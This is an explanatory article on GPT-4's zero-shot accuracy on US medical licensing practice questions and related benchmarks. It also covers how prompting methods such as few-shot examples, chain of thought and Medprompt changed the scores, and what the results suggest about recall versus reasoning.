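# GPT-4's zero-shot scores on medical licensing questions, and what they show about recall and reasoning

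## The exam, the model and the terms of the question

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. OpenAI released it in March 2023. That month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had correctly answered about 84% of official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), where about 60% is usually enough to pass. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, used a general-purpose model with no special medical training and gave it no solved examples before the questions.

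Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but their scores raise the same question of whether a high mark reflects recall or reasoning. An exam percentage does not distinguish between the two. The mark could come from stored text, since the training data included a great deal of the public internet, which is full of medical writing. It could also come from something closer to clinical reasoning, in which a doctor combines the findings of a case with medical knowledge to reach a diagnosis or a plan, and revises it when the findings change.

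### The exam

The USMLE is part of the route to a medical licence in the United States. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state authorities that license doctors, runs it jointly with the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops assessments. The exam has three parts, called Steps. On the timetable in USMLE (2024), students take Step 1 in the second year of medical school and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge in the third or fourth. They take Step 3 after starting residency, the supervised training that follows medical school.

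Step 1 has up to 280 questions on the basic sciences, with an emphasis on how diseases and treatments work. Step 2 has up to 318 questions on the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 takes two days and has up to 412 multiple-choice questions on what a doctor needs to know to practise without supervision.

The 60% passing mark is a rule of thumb. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, examinees typically need to answer about that share of questions correctly, but the exact share varies by Step and test version. The program reports Step 1 only as a pass or a fail. Steps 2 and 3 are scored on a three-digit scale, and USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* gives the current passing scores as 218 for Step 2 and 200 for Step 3. Those scores are not percentages, so a model's percentage on practice questions can't be compared with them directly.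 The 60% mark supports only the conclusion that a model scoring well above it would probably have passed the multiple-choice part.

According to USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content*, Step 3 also contains 13 simulated patients, each with a limit of 10 or 20 minutes. The examinee reads a short description of a patient, types orders for tests, drugs or procedures in free text, and moves a simulated clock forward to see the results, during which the patient may get better or worse. One sample case in USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations* concerns a 65-year-old man with sudden chest pain, low blood pressure and no breath sounds, because trapped air is compressing his lung (a tension pneumothorax). The best course is to release the air with a needle at once, then insert a chest tube, then take an X-ray to check the tube. An examinee who orders the X-ray before treating him loses marks.

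The case simulations in Step 3 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) have no answer options, and the timing and order of the examinee's actions affect the score. Nori and colleagues did not test GPT-4 on these simulations, so their percentages cover only the multiple-choice questions.

### The question sets

Nori and colleagues had no access to questions from recent live exams, so they used substitutes. Two sets came from the exam's makers. The NBME sells its Self-Assessments to candidates as practice tests, and the researchers bought 2,173 questions, with 1,197 for Step 1, 800 for Step 2 and 176 for Step 3. The USMLE Sample Exam has 376 questions and is free to download from the USMLE website. In both sets, roughly one question in seven refers to a photograph, graph or other medium, which the text-only version of GPT-4 in the study did not receive.

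The other four sets are public benchmarks, collections of questions that researchers use to compare models. MedQA is the closest to the USMLE. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled 12,723 English questions from free online sources and kept 1,273 of them as a test set. They describe the material as a mixture of real exams and mock tests, but USMLE (2023) reviewed MedQA and attributed the questions to a test-preparation company with no connection to the exam. The questions do imitate the exam's style. They average about 117 words, and many describe a patient before asking for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. MedQA has a version with five answer options and another with four, made by removing one wrong option. Blind guessing would score about 20% on the first and 25% on the second, and papers do not always make clear which version they used.

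MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger and reads quite differently. It contains about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. The questions average 13 words, which leaves little room for a patient's history, though Pal and colleagues found questions on diagnosis, treatment and multi-step reasoning as well as plain facts. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes the set.

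Each PubMedQA item consists of the abstract of a biomedical paper and a research question to be answered yes, no or maybe. It therefore tests reading more than stored medical knowledge. MMLU is a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Nori and colleagues used six of them, including anatomy, medical genetics and professional medicine.

### The model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The model acquires whatever medical knowledge it has because that knowledge helps it predict text, not because anyone enters medical facts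 one by one.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in this way on public data, such as internet text, and on data it licensed from others. Nearly all of it dates from before the end of September 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size or the make-up of its training data, so outsiders cannot simply search the data for exam questions.

This first phase yields the base model, which continues documents. A document that contains one exam question may well continue with another question instead of an answer. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4 further with human feedback. People judged its responses, and the training made the kind they preferred more likely. OpenAI released the resulting model to the public. The company wrote in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that exam ability seems to come mainly from the first phase and that the human feedback did not improve it. If so, an explanation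 of the medical scores has to start with what the model learned from text, and the later tuning matters mostly for helping the model use it in answers.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. In zero-shot prompting it contains the question and no solved examples. With an invented question, far easier than anything in the USMLE, it might look like this:

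> Which vitamin prevents scurvy? (A) Vitamin A (B) Vitamin B12 (C) Vitamin C (D) Vitamin D. Answer: (

Nori and colleagues ended their prompts with an open bracket so that a letter would be the natural next token. They also biased the model so strongly towards the valid letters that it would produce nothing else. In their main tests, the model therefore answered with a single token and wrote out no intermediate steps first.

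Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples, often five, before the same question. With a single example:

> Which organ produces insulin? (A) Liver (B) Pancreas (C) Spleen (D) Kidney. Answer: (B)
>
> Which vitamin prevents scurvy? (A) Vitamin A (B) Vitamin B12 (C) Vitamin C (D) Vitamin D. Answer: (

The line about insulin shows the model what kind of task this is and what form the answer takes, but it contains no information about scurvy. The model's weights do not change, and nothing carries over to the next prompt.

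In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further, for instance on the 10,178 questions in MedQA's training set. This changes the model's weights, and the effect persists in every later use.

"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt. A model can be tested zero-shot on a disease mentioned thousands of times in its training data, or even on a question that appeared there word for word.

### What a right answer can rest on

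One of the MedQA cases that Jin and colleagues print goes roughly as follows. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex with someone he met on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The examinee must choose the cause of his symptoms from chlamydia (the correct answer), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

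A model might produce that answer by remembering the question. If the case and its answer appeared in the training data, the model could recognize the opening lines and recall the right option without reasoning from the patient's details.

The model might instead use a remembered fact. Jin and colleagues attach to this case a passage from a standard textbook that nearly describes the man. According to the passage, at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs of urethritis, but they generally have white cells in the urine. Once the model has matched the case to that passage, it has hardly anything left to work out.

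Or it might infer the answer from the case. White cells in the urine suggest inflammation, probably an infection. The negative culture counts against the usual bacteria, which would have grown. Unprotected sex makes a sexually transmitted organism more likely, and syphilis tends to begin with a sore, which this patient does not have. Chlamydia does not grow in a routine urine culture, so it fits all the findings. A student who had never read the textbook passage could reach the answer by combining these facts.

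All of these routes earn the same mark, so researchers need more than a count of correct answers to tell which one a model took. The routes also overlap more than the example suggests, because inference needs remembered facts at each step. Pattern matching falls between recall and inference. A test-taker links "young man, unprotected sex, negative culture" to "chlamydia" through long association, without working through the steps.

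In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write out its steps on 50 USMLE-style questions. A medical expert on the team marked each text for reasoning, recall of knowledge and reading comprehension. Of the 34 texts that ended in a wrong answer, 29 contained a faulty reasoning step and 25 contained wrong or insufficient knowledge, so at least 20 had both. The sample was small, only one person marked it, and the steps a model writes down are not necessarily what produced its answer. Still, the overlap suggests that weak recall and weak reasoning often occurred together in that model.

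### Scores before GPT-4

In 2020, Jin and colleagues' best system scored 36.7% on the English part of MedQA, with four options per question. It searched a collection of medical textbooks for relevant passages and passed them to a smaller language model. In 2022, Liévin and colleagues got a higher score, 46.0%, from InstructGPT using a zero-shot prompt, without textbooks or medical fine-tuning. They later got 60.2% from a related model, Codex, by adding five solved examples to the prompt and combining 100 sampled answers to each question.

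Nori and colleagues cite a preliminary result of 67.2% on the four-option MedQA for Google's Med-PaLM. Google had adapted a general model to medicine, and the score also depended on solved examples, written-out steps and the pooling of several answers. The gap between 46.0% and 67.2% therefore reflects differences in method as well as progress in the models.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, drew wide public attention to the subject. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested it on the Sample Exam without the image-based questions and described the result as at or near the pass mark. On the questions in their original multiple-choice form, it scored 55.8% on Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 and 61.3% on Step 3. These figures exclude responses that the graders judged indeterminate. Counting them as wrong lowers the scores to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%.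 The lower figures are the fairer comparison, because a human candidate gets no credit for an indeterminate answer. By those figures, ChatGPT fell short of the pass mark on every Step, and far short on Step 1.

The choice of questions affected scores about as much as the grading did. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, by Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, found that ChatGPT correctly answered 64.4% of a set of free NBME Step 1 questions, but only 44% of Step 1 questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. The older GPT-3 did no better than chance on either set.

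In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, the USMLE program responded that ChatGPT's success on the practice questions was unsurprising, because the material largely reflects medical knowledge available online. It added that the studies had left out pictures, heart sounds and the simulated patients, and that the evidence did not yet support claims that AI could pass the Steps. It also said that it would not be surprised by a dramatic improvement.

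## What GPT-4 scored

A month later, Nori and colleagues reported that GPT-4, with a zero-shot prompt, answered 84.31% of the questions correctly on the Sample Exam, which Kung and colleagues had already tried on ChatGPT. It scored 83.76% on the much larger Self-Assessments. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 56.91% and 49.10% on the same tests, below the 60% mark that GPT-4 exceeded by more than 20 points on both.

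### The procedure

Nori and colleagues built their prompts from a template that Google's Med-PaLM team had used, so that the two groups' scores would be comparable. The template opens with a sentence introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge. It then has slots for solved examples (empty in the zero-shot tests), background text (such as a PubMedQA abstract), the question and the lettered options, and it ends with the word "Answer" and an open bracket. Because OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 for conversation, Nori and colleagues rearranged the same material as a chat in which the model's reply already began with "Answer" and the bracket.

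One published question describes a 40-year-old woman with high blood calcium, a recent kidney stone and a raised level of parathyroid hormone. The task is to choose which of six mechanisms explains how the hormone raises calcium. GPT-4 correctly answered F, increased production of the active form of vitamin D.

To bias the output towards valid letters, the researchers added 25 to each letter's logit, the raw score that the model computes for every token before converting the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so adding 25 multiplies a letter's odds against any token that isn't a valid letter by *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion. The output is then practically certain to be a valid letter. The odds between the letters don't change, because each got the same bonus. If the model favoured C over A by three to one before the change, it still did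 afterwards.

Limiting each answer to a single token made marking simple, because no answer could be indeterminate, whereas many of ChatGPT's were in Kung and colleagues' test. GPT-4 also could not decline a question, even one about a photograph it had not received. Any working-out had to happen inside the network as it calculated that token.

### Zero-shot scores

A score on a limited set of questions is an estimate of how often the model would be right on questions of that kind. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. GPT-4 scored 84.31% on 376 Sample Exam questions, which gives a margin of 3.7 percentage points. Its score of 78.87% on 1,273 MedQA questions gives a margin of 2.2 points. The table lists margins calculated this way beside Nori and colleagues' zero-shot scores.

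| Question set | Questions | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Margin for GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment, Step 1 | 1,197 | 49.62 | 83.46 | ±2.1 |
| Self-Assessment, Step 2 | 800 | 48.12 | 84.75 | ±2.5 |
| Self-Assessment, Step 3 | 176 | 50.00 | 81.25 | ±5.8 |
| **Self-Assessment, all** | 2,173 | 49.10 | 83.76 | ±1.6 |
| Sample Exam, Step 1 | 119 | 51.26 | 80.67 | ±7.1 |
| Sample Exam, Step 2 | 120 | 60.83 | 81.67 | ±6.9 |
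| Sample Exam, Step 3 | 137 | 58.39 | 89.78 | ±5.1 |
| **Sample Exam, all** | 376 | 56.91 | 84.31 | ±3.7 |
| MedQA (US), four options | 1,273 | 50.82 | 78.87 | ±2.2 |
| MedQA (US), five options | 1,273 | 44.62 | 74.71 | ±2.4 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 50.08 | 69.52 | ±1.4 |

These margins are all much smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, or between GPT-4 and the pass mark. The differences between Steps are much less certain. GPT-4 scored lowest on Step 3 in the Self-Assessments but highest on Step 3 in the Sample Exam, so the figures do not show that any one Step was easier for it than the others. The margins also account only for chance in which questions a set contains, not for problems that could affect the whole set, such as earlier exposure to the questions.

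GPT-4 scored 78.87% on MedQA with four options per question and 74.71% with five. Random guessing explains only part of that drop. If GPT-4 had answered 71.8% of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random on the rest, it would have scored 78.87% with four options and about 77.5% with five. The extra wrong option seems to have led the model to miss some questions it would otherwise have got right, so the score depends partly on how plausible the wrong options are.

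MedQA also has sections from Chinese-language licensing exams. GPT-4 scored 71.07% on the questions from mainland China, which have five options, and 82.17% on those from Taiwan, which have four. Its score on the Taiwanese questions was higher than on the four-option American questions. On the six MMLU subjects, its zero-shot scores ranged from 76.88% in college medicine to 95.14% in college biology. It scored 93.01% in professional medicine.

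PubMedQA was the exception to GPT-4's general lead. GPT-4 scored 75.20%, while Flan-PaLM, the general model that Google adapted into Med-PaLM, scored 79.0% with a few solved examples in its prompt. GPT-4 also beat GPT-3.5 by less than four points, a much smaller margin than on the other sets. Since PubMedQA tests reading more than stored knowledge, the smaller margin would fit the idea that much of GPT-4's advantage on the other sets came from knowing more, although PubMedQA also has a different answer format.

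### Higher figures in circulation

Several higher numbers circulate as GPT-4's zero-shot results. Two come from the study's introduction, where Nori and colleagues give zero-shot averages of 86.65% for the Self-Assessments and 86.7% for the Sample Exam. Their tables list both as five-shot scores. The GPT-3.5 figures in the same sentence, 53.61% and 58.78%, are also five-shot scores, so all four numbers evidently come from the wrong columns. The tables are more reliable because the zero-shot scores for the three Steps, weighted by number of questions, match the overall 83.76% and 84.31%, and a separate table on image questions also labels these averages zero-shot.

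People also often quote 86.1% as GPT-4's score on MedQA. The unreleased base model got that score with five solved examples in the prompt and four options per question. The released model's zero-shot score on the same questions is about seven points lower. Confusing the two scores hardly matters when judging whether GPT-4 would have passed, but it matters a good deal when comparing models, because a few points often decide the ranking.

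### The base model's lead

The base model outscored the released one even without solved examples. Nori and colleagues, who had access to both, put the difference at three to five points. Their scores by Step give the base model zero-shot averages of 87.3% on the Self-Assessments and 88.6% on the Sample Exam. It scored 84.45% on four-option MedQA and 80.40% on PubMedQA, slightly ahead of Flan-PaLM. Among the official sets, its lead over the released model was widest on Step 2 of the Self-Assessments, at 90.62% to 84.75%.

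OpenAI found no such gap in its own tests, where the base and released models did equally well on average across multiple-choice questions from many exams. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's average includes subjects such as law, history and economics, and gains in some subjects can offset losses in others. Nori and colleagues suggest that tuning GPT-4 for safety and for following instructions reduced its accuracy on medical questions. The prompt format may also have contributed, since they adapted it for the chat-tuned model, and their comparison does not separate the two effects.

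Either way, the base model's scores support OpenAI's statement that exam ability comes mainly from the first phase of training.

### Questions without their pictures

GPT-4 scored 86.39% on the text-only questions in the Self-Assessment and 85.63% on those in the Sample Exam. Without seeing the exams' photographs and graphs, it still correctly answered 68.15% of the 314 Self-Assessment questions that refer to one, and 75.51% of the 49 such questions in the Sample Exam. The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points because it is based on so few questions.

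One explanation is that the written case often contains enough information to answer the question. Nori and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old man who has had heartburn for ten years after late meals and spicy food. The question refers to a photograph of his lower oesophagus and asks for the most likely cause. GPT-4 correctly chose excessive relaxation of the muscle at the bottom of the oesophagus. When the researchers asked how it could tell without the photograph, it answered that the history pointed to acid reflux and that excessive relaxation of this muscle is the most common cause of reflux. GPT-4 produced this explanation after choosing its answer, so the explanation is weak evidence of how the model made the choice. But the argument is sound, and a student could have answered the question without the photograph.

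GPT-4 may instead have relied on clues that have little to do with the patient, such as which diagnoses are common or which option looks like the answer to an exam question. It might even have memorised the question, although Nori and colleagues looked for memorised USMLE questions and found none.

Later models can benefit from such clues. For *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) collected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. One of the researchers, Eric Horvitz, also co-wrote the GPT-4 study. Many of the questions consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would score 20%, but without the images OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.71% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.14%. The researchers attribute the scores above chance to associations between questions and options,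 the frequency of diagnoses, or memorised items. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer without the image, which GPT-4 could not have done under the letters-only procedure of 2023.

The best evidence of how missing images affected GPT-4's score comes from a comparison with GPT-4V, a version that accepts images. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, gave both models the Sample Exam, in which they counted 51 image questions. GPT-4 answered 33 of these correctly without the pictures, and GPT-4V answered 44 with them. GPT-4V also answered more of the other 325 questions correctly, 297 against 282, so it was probably a somewhat stronger model. But its lead was about 22 percentage points on the image questions and less than 5 on the rest, so the pictures evidently carried useful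 information.

Yang and colleagues also used 26 image questions from a practice exam for radiologists. GPT-4 got only 7 right without the pictures, while GPT-4V got 19 right with them. If clues in the options were enough to produce a high score, GPT-4 should have done better. The set is small, but the result suggests that GPT-4 did well on the USMLE's image questions mainly because their text is so informative. Given the results from Gu and colleagues, though, some of the right answers included in the 84% probably didn't depend on anything in the case.

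### How far GPT-4's probabilities could be trusted

Since the model computes a probability for each letter, researchers can check whether it is well calibrated. If it is, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 will be right. Nori and colleagues grouped the answers to the official questions by the probability of the chosen letter, then compared each group's average probability with its share of right answers. Where GPT-4's average was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was far more overconfident, and was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

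The base model may also have been better calibrated than the tuned model. OpenAI reports that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, and that later tuning made the match significantly worse.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) later compared how well two measures distinguish right answers from wrong ones: the probability a model assigns to its answer (the token probability) and the confidence it states. They gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and asked each for a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. When one right and one wrong GPT-4 answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher token probability in about 82% of cases. The figure for the confidence rating is 61%, and chance would give 50%. GPT-4 was right 94%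 of the time when its token probability was close to 100%, and 57% of the time otherwise. All nine models tended towards overconfidence.

Good calibration does not settle whether GPT-4 recalled its answers or worked them out, because a student who has memorised half a textbook also knows fairly well which half they memorised. It does rule out the possibility that GPT-4 is equally confident in every answer, and it gives researchers a second measurement, besides the score, for comparing questions.

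### Results from other teams

Because OpenAI was involved in the original study, it matters that outsiders got similar results. In the closest replication, Yang and colleagues tested a September 2023 version of GPT-4 on the same 376 Sample Exam questions. It answered 315 correctly, or 83.8%. Nori and colleagues reported 84.31%, which corresponds to 317 correct answers.

Two versions of GPT-4 can get similar overall scores while answering some questions differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions the same USMLE questions. They asked the model to write out its steps, so the test does not exactly repeat the one-letter procedure. The score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Some wrong answers became right, while a larger number of right ones became wrong.

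*Family medicine.* Wang, Mainous and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of the Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT-4)*, used an exam that American doctors take while training in family medicine. Its 193 scored questions date from October 2022, a year after GPT-4's main training data ends. With a zero-shot prompt that asked only for a letter, GPT-4 scored 84%, against 56% for GPT-3.5. Residents in their third and final year averaged 68%. Both GPT-4's score and its gain over GPT-3.5 closely resemble those on the official practice sets, though this exam is not part of the USMLE and has so few questions that the margin of error is about five points.

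A week later, the researchers again asked GPT-4 the 30 questions it had got wrong, and it answered 9 correctly. They call this self-refinement and give a revised score of 89%. Self-refinement is a poor description, because prompts do not change a model's weights and GPT-4 had learned nothing in the meantime. The revised score is also doubtful, because the researchers did not repeat the 163 questions GPT-4 had got right. Given the changes that Chen and colleagues saw, some of those answers might well have been wrong the second time, so the first score of 84% is fairer.

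A senior family doctor talked with GPT-4 about the 21 questions it got wrong both times. The team attributed 11 errors to outdated medical knowledge and 9 to overlooked details in the case, such as a patient's low count of immune cells. The remaining error involved an image. This analysis rests largely on one doctor's conversations with the model, but it suggests that GPT-4 lacked the right fact about as often as it failed to use one given in the question.

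*Question banks.* In *ChatGPT-4 Omni Performance in USMLE Disciplines and Clinical Skills*, Bicknell, Butler and colleagues (2024) used 750 image-free questions from commercial banks that medical students use for practice. GPT-4 answered 81.1% correctly and GPT-3.5 60.0%, while the students averaged 59.3%. The prompt asked for an explanation with each answer, which again departs from the one-letter procedure. GPT-4 scored 83.5% on questions about the most likely diagnosis and 77.0% on questions about the next step in treatment, but with fewer than 180 questions of each type, that difference could be chance. GPT-4 also did worse on the questions that students more often got wrong. Its scores by subject ranged from 21 out of 22 in internal medicine to 12 out of 24 in physiology, though these groups are too small to rank the subjects reliably.

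*Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 194 of 229 questions (84.7%) from another commercial set, written in the style of Step 3. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* cites earlier studies with similar results from other countries, in which GPT-4 scored 80% on Japan's medical licensing exam, 85% on Germany's and 87% on the Spanish exam for entry to specialist training.

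GPT-4 scored lower on questions for specialists. OpenAI reported a score of 75% on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a study course for specialists in internal medicine. *Performance of ChatGPT in Board Examinations for Specialists* reports a zero-shot score of 45.8% on 500 questions from the Japanese board exam for eye specialists, about twice GPT-3.5's 22.4% but below the human examinees' average of 65.7%. The language, the narrow specialty and the many questions with more than one right answer may all have lowered GPT-4's score. Its typical score of about 84% on broad exams for doctors in training is therefore a poor guide to how it would have scored on a specialist exam.

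## What examples and written steps add to a zero-shot prompt

GPT-4 scored 84% on the official practice sets with a deliberately plain prompt. When Nori and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, the score rose by two to three percentage points. Eight months later, a team of mostly Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score on MedQA from about 82% to 90% by using a more elaborate prompt, without changing the model's weights. Because better prompts were enough to raise the scores, the earlier scores did not show everything the model could do.

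### What solved examples do

Solved examples can affect the answer only as text in the prompt, because the model's weights stay fixed. They make some continuations more probable than they would be after the question alone.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of adding examples to a prompt when they introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They usually gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. They noted that a prompt without examples can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not understand what a short instruction means. Someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash has to guess which columns to include, unless they are shown a finished table.

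Examples also helped GPT-3 with plain factual questions. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, which it had to answer from memory, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. The answer to one trivia question rarely reveals the answer to another, so the examples probably helped GPT-3 produce facts it had already stored. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or merely recognises one from its training.

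In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct answers. They used 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, and usually 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks and 2.6 on classification tasks. It should have fallen much further if the models had learned the task from the pairing of questions and answers.

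Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer from the question in the usual way. The examples evidently helped by showing what kind of text to expect, what sort of answer was possible and how the two were laid out together. All these models were weaker than GPT-4, which may make more use of the examples' content.

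A medical example can also help more directly if it happens to resemble the case. If a solved question about another patient explained that chlamydia does not grow in a routine culture, it would supply one of the facts needed to diagnose the man with pain on urination and a negative urine culture.

### GPT-4 with five examples

For each question, Nori and colleagues drew five examples at random from the rest of the same question set. A Self-Assessment question therefore came after five other Self-Assessment questions with their correct answers. The table gives GPT-4's five-shot scores and the changes from zero-shot for GPT-4, the base model and GPT-3.5. The base model's changes on the two official sets are calculated from its scores on each Step, weighted by the number of questions.

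| Question set | GPT-4, five-shot (%) | Change for GPT-4 (points) | Change for base model | Change for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment | 86.65 | +2.9 | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| Sample Exam | 86.70 | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| MedQA (US), four options | 81.38 | +2.5 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| MedQA (US), five options | 78.63 | +3.9 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| MedMCQA | 72.36 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| PubMedQA | 74.40 | −0.8 | −3.0 | −11.4 |

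Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Because both prompts used the same questions, what matters is how many marks changed in each direction. If *b* questions went from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong, the usual test (McNemar's) computes

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. On the Self-Assessments, GPT-4 got 63 more questions right with examples. Even if it had never missed the same question under both prompts, only 643 marks could have changed, and *z* would still be about 2.5. That gain is therefore larger than chance would readily explain. The gain on the Sample Exam amounts to nine questions, and it passes the test only if no more than 21 marks changed in all. The loss on PubMedQA is four questions out of 500.

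The examples added so little probably in part because the zero-shot prompt's opening line and the bias towards valid letters had already fixed the format and the set of possible answers.

The base model gained even less from the examples. It has had no training in following instructions, but the zero-shot prompt already looks like a page from a book of exam questions, which suits a model that continues documents. The examples narrowed the base model's lead over the released model from 3.5 points to 1.7 on the Self-Assessments, and from 6.7 to 3.6 on five-option MedQA. Some of the released model's zero-shot deficit may therefore have come from how it handled a prompt without examples, rather than from medical knowledge lost in tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lead shrank by less than a point on four-option MedQA.

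Choosing the examples carefully made no clear difference. Google's Med-PaLM team had worked with clinicians to select examples for each question set, and Nori and colleagues tried the same ones on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher with the clinicians' examples than with random ones on four-option MedQA (82.33% versus 81.38%), but slightly lower on five-option MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. If GPT-4 had been learning medicine from the examples, expert selection would probably have mattered more.

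### Asking the model to write out its reasoning

A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The letters-only test did not allow these steps. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next, so it can build on intermediate results. The model also does more computation before it gives a letter.

Nori and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step on the Sample Exam, then gave its response back to it and asked for the letter of the answer. They saw no improvement, though they warned that a different wording of the prompt might do better.

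Earlier models had given much the same result. Liévin and colleagues tried "Let's think step by step" on InstructGPT, along with 29 variants for medicine, such as an instruction to think like a medical expert. InstructGPT averaged 46.1% on MedQA with the five prompts they selected for full testing, compared with 46.0% when it answered directly. The written steps lowered its score from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubMedQA. A majority vote over six prompts, including the direct one, helped more than any single wording and reached 50.0% on MedQA.

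Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 papers in *To CoT or not to CoT?* and collected 1,218 comparisons of answers with and without a chain of thought. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the averages were 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. In their own tests on MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or response. Most licensing questions require no calculation, so on this evidence written steps should add little or nothing to scores on them.

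Results from newer models mostly agree. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports limited benefits from chain-of-thought prompts on medical questions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports that written reasoning can lower scores when the task is to interpret clinical text. In four models, including GPT-4o, scores were lower when the chains were longer. Items with longer chains also tend to be harder, but scores for direct answers to the same items fell much less, so difficulty can't explain the whole drop.

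Written reasoning can still help on licensing questions. Liévin and colleagues found that Codex did badly when they only told it to think step by step, and far better when the prompt contained five examples with their reasoning written out. Examples with written reasoning became the core of the most successful prompt for GPT-4.

### Medprompt

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (November 2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues described a procedure they called Medprompt. It has a preparation stage that runs once and a second stage that runs for every test question.

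The preparation uses training questions whose correct answers are known. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question and picks an answer. If the answer is wrong, the researchers discard the question because they can't trust the reasoning. Some faulty reasoning still gets through, because it sometimes leads to the right answer. A smaller model converts each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

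When a test question comes in, the same small model converts it too, and the software looks for the five stored questions closest to it. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A question about a child with a rash will tend to bring up other questions about children with rashes. These five examples, with GPT-4's own reasoning and the correct answers, go into the prompt ahead of the test question. GPT-4 then imitates the pattern by writing out its reasoning before it chooses.

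The procedure runs that last part five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes a majority vote. Each vote counts for an option's content, not its letter. Suppose the model tends to pick C when it is unsure. With a fixed order, this tendency would favour the same option in every run. Shuffling puts different options under C, so those votes are spread across several options, while an option the model picks for its content continues to receive votes whatever its letter.

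Medprompt scored 90.2% on four-option MedQA. The best earlier result was 86.5%, from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine that needed as many as 44 calls per question where Medprompt needed five. To see which parts mattered, the team added them one at a time. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the score at each stage:

| Prompt | MedQA score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
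| Zero-shot | 81.7 | |
| Five random examples | 83.9 | +2.2 |
| Five random examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3 | +3.4 |
| Five similar examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| The same, with a vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2 | +1.8 |

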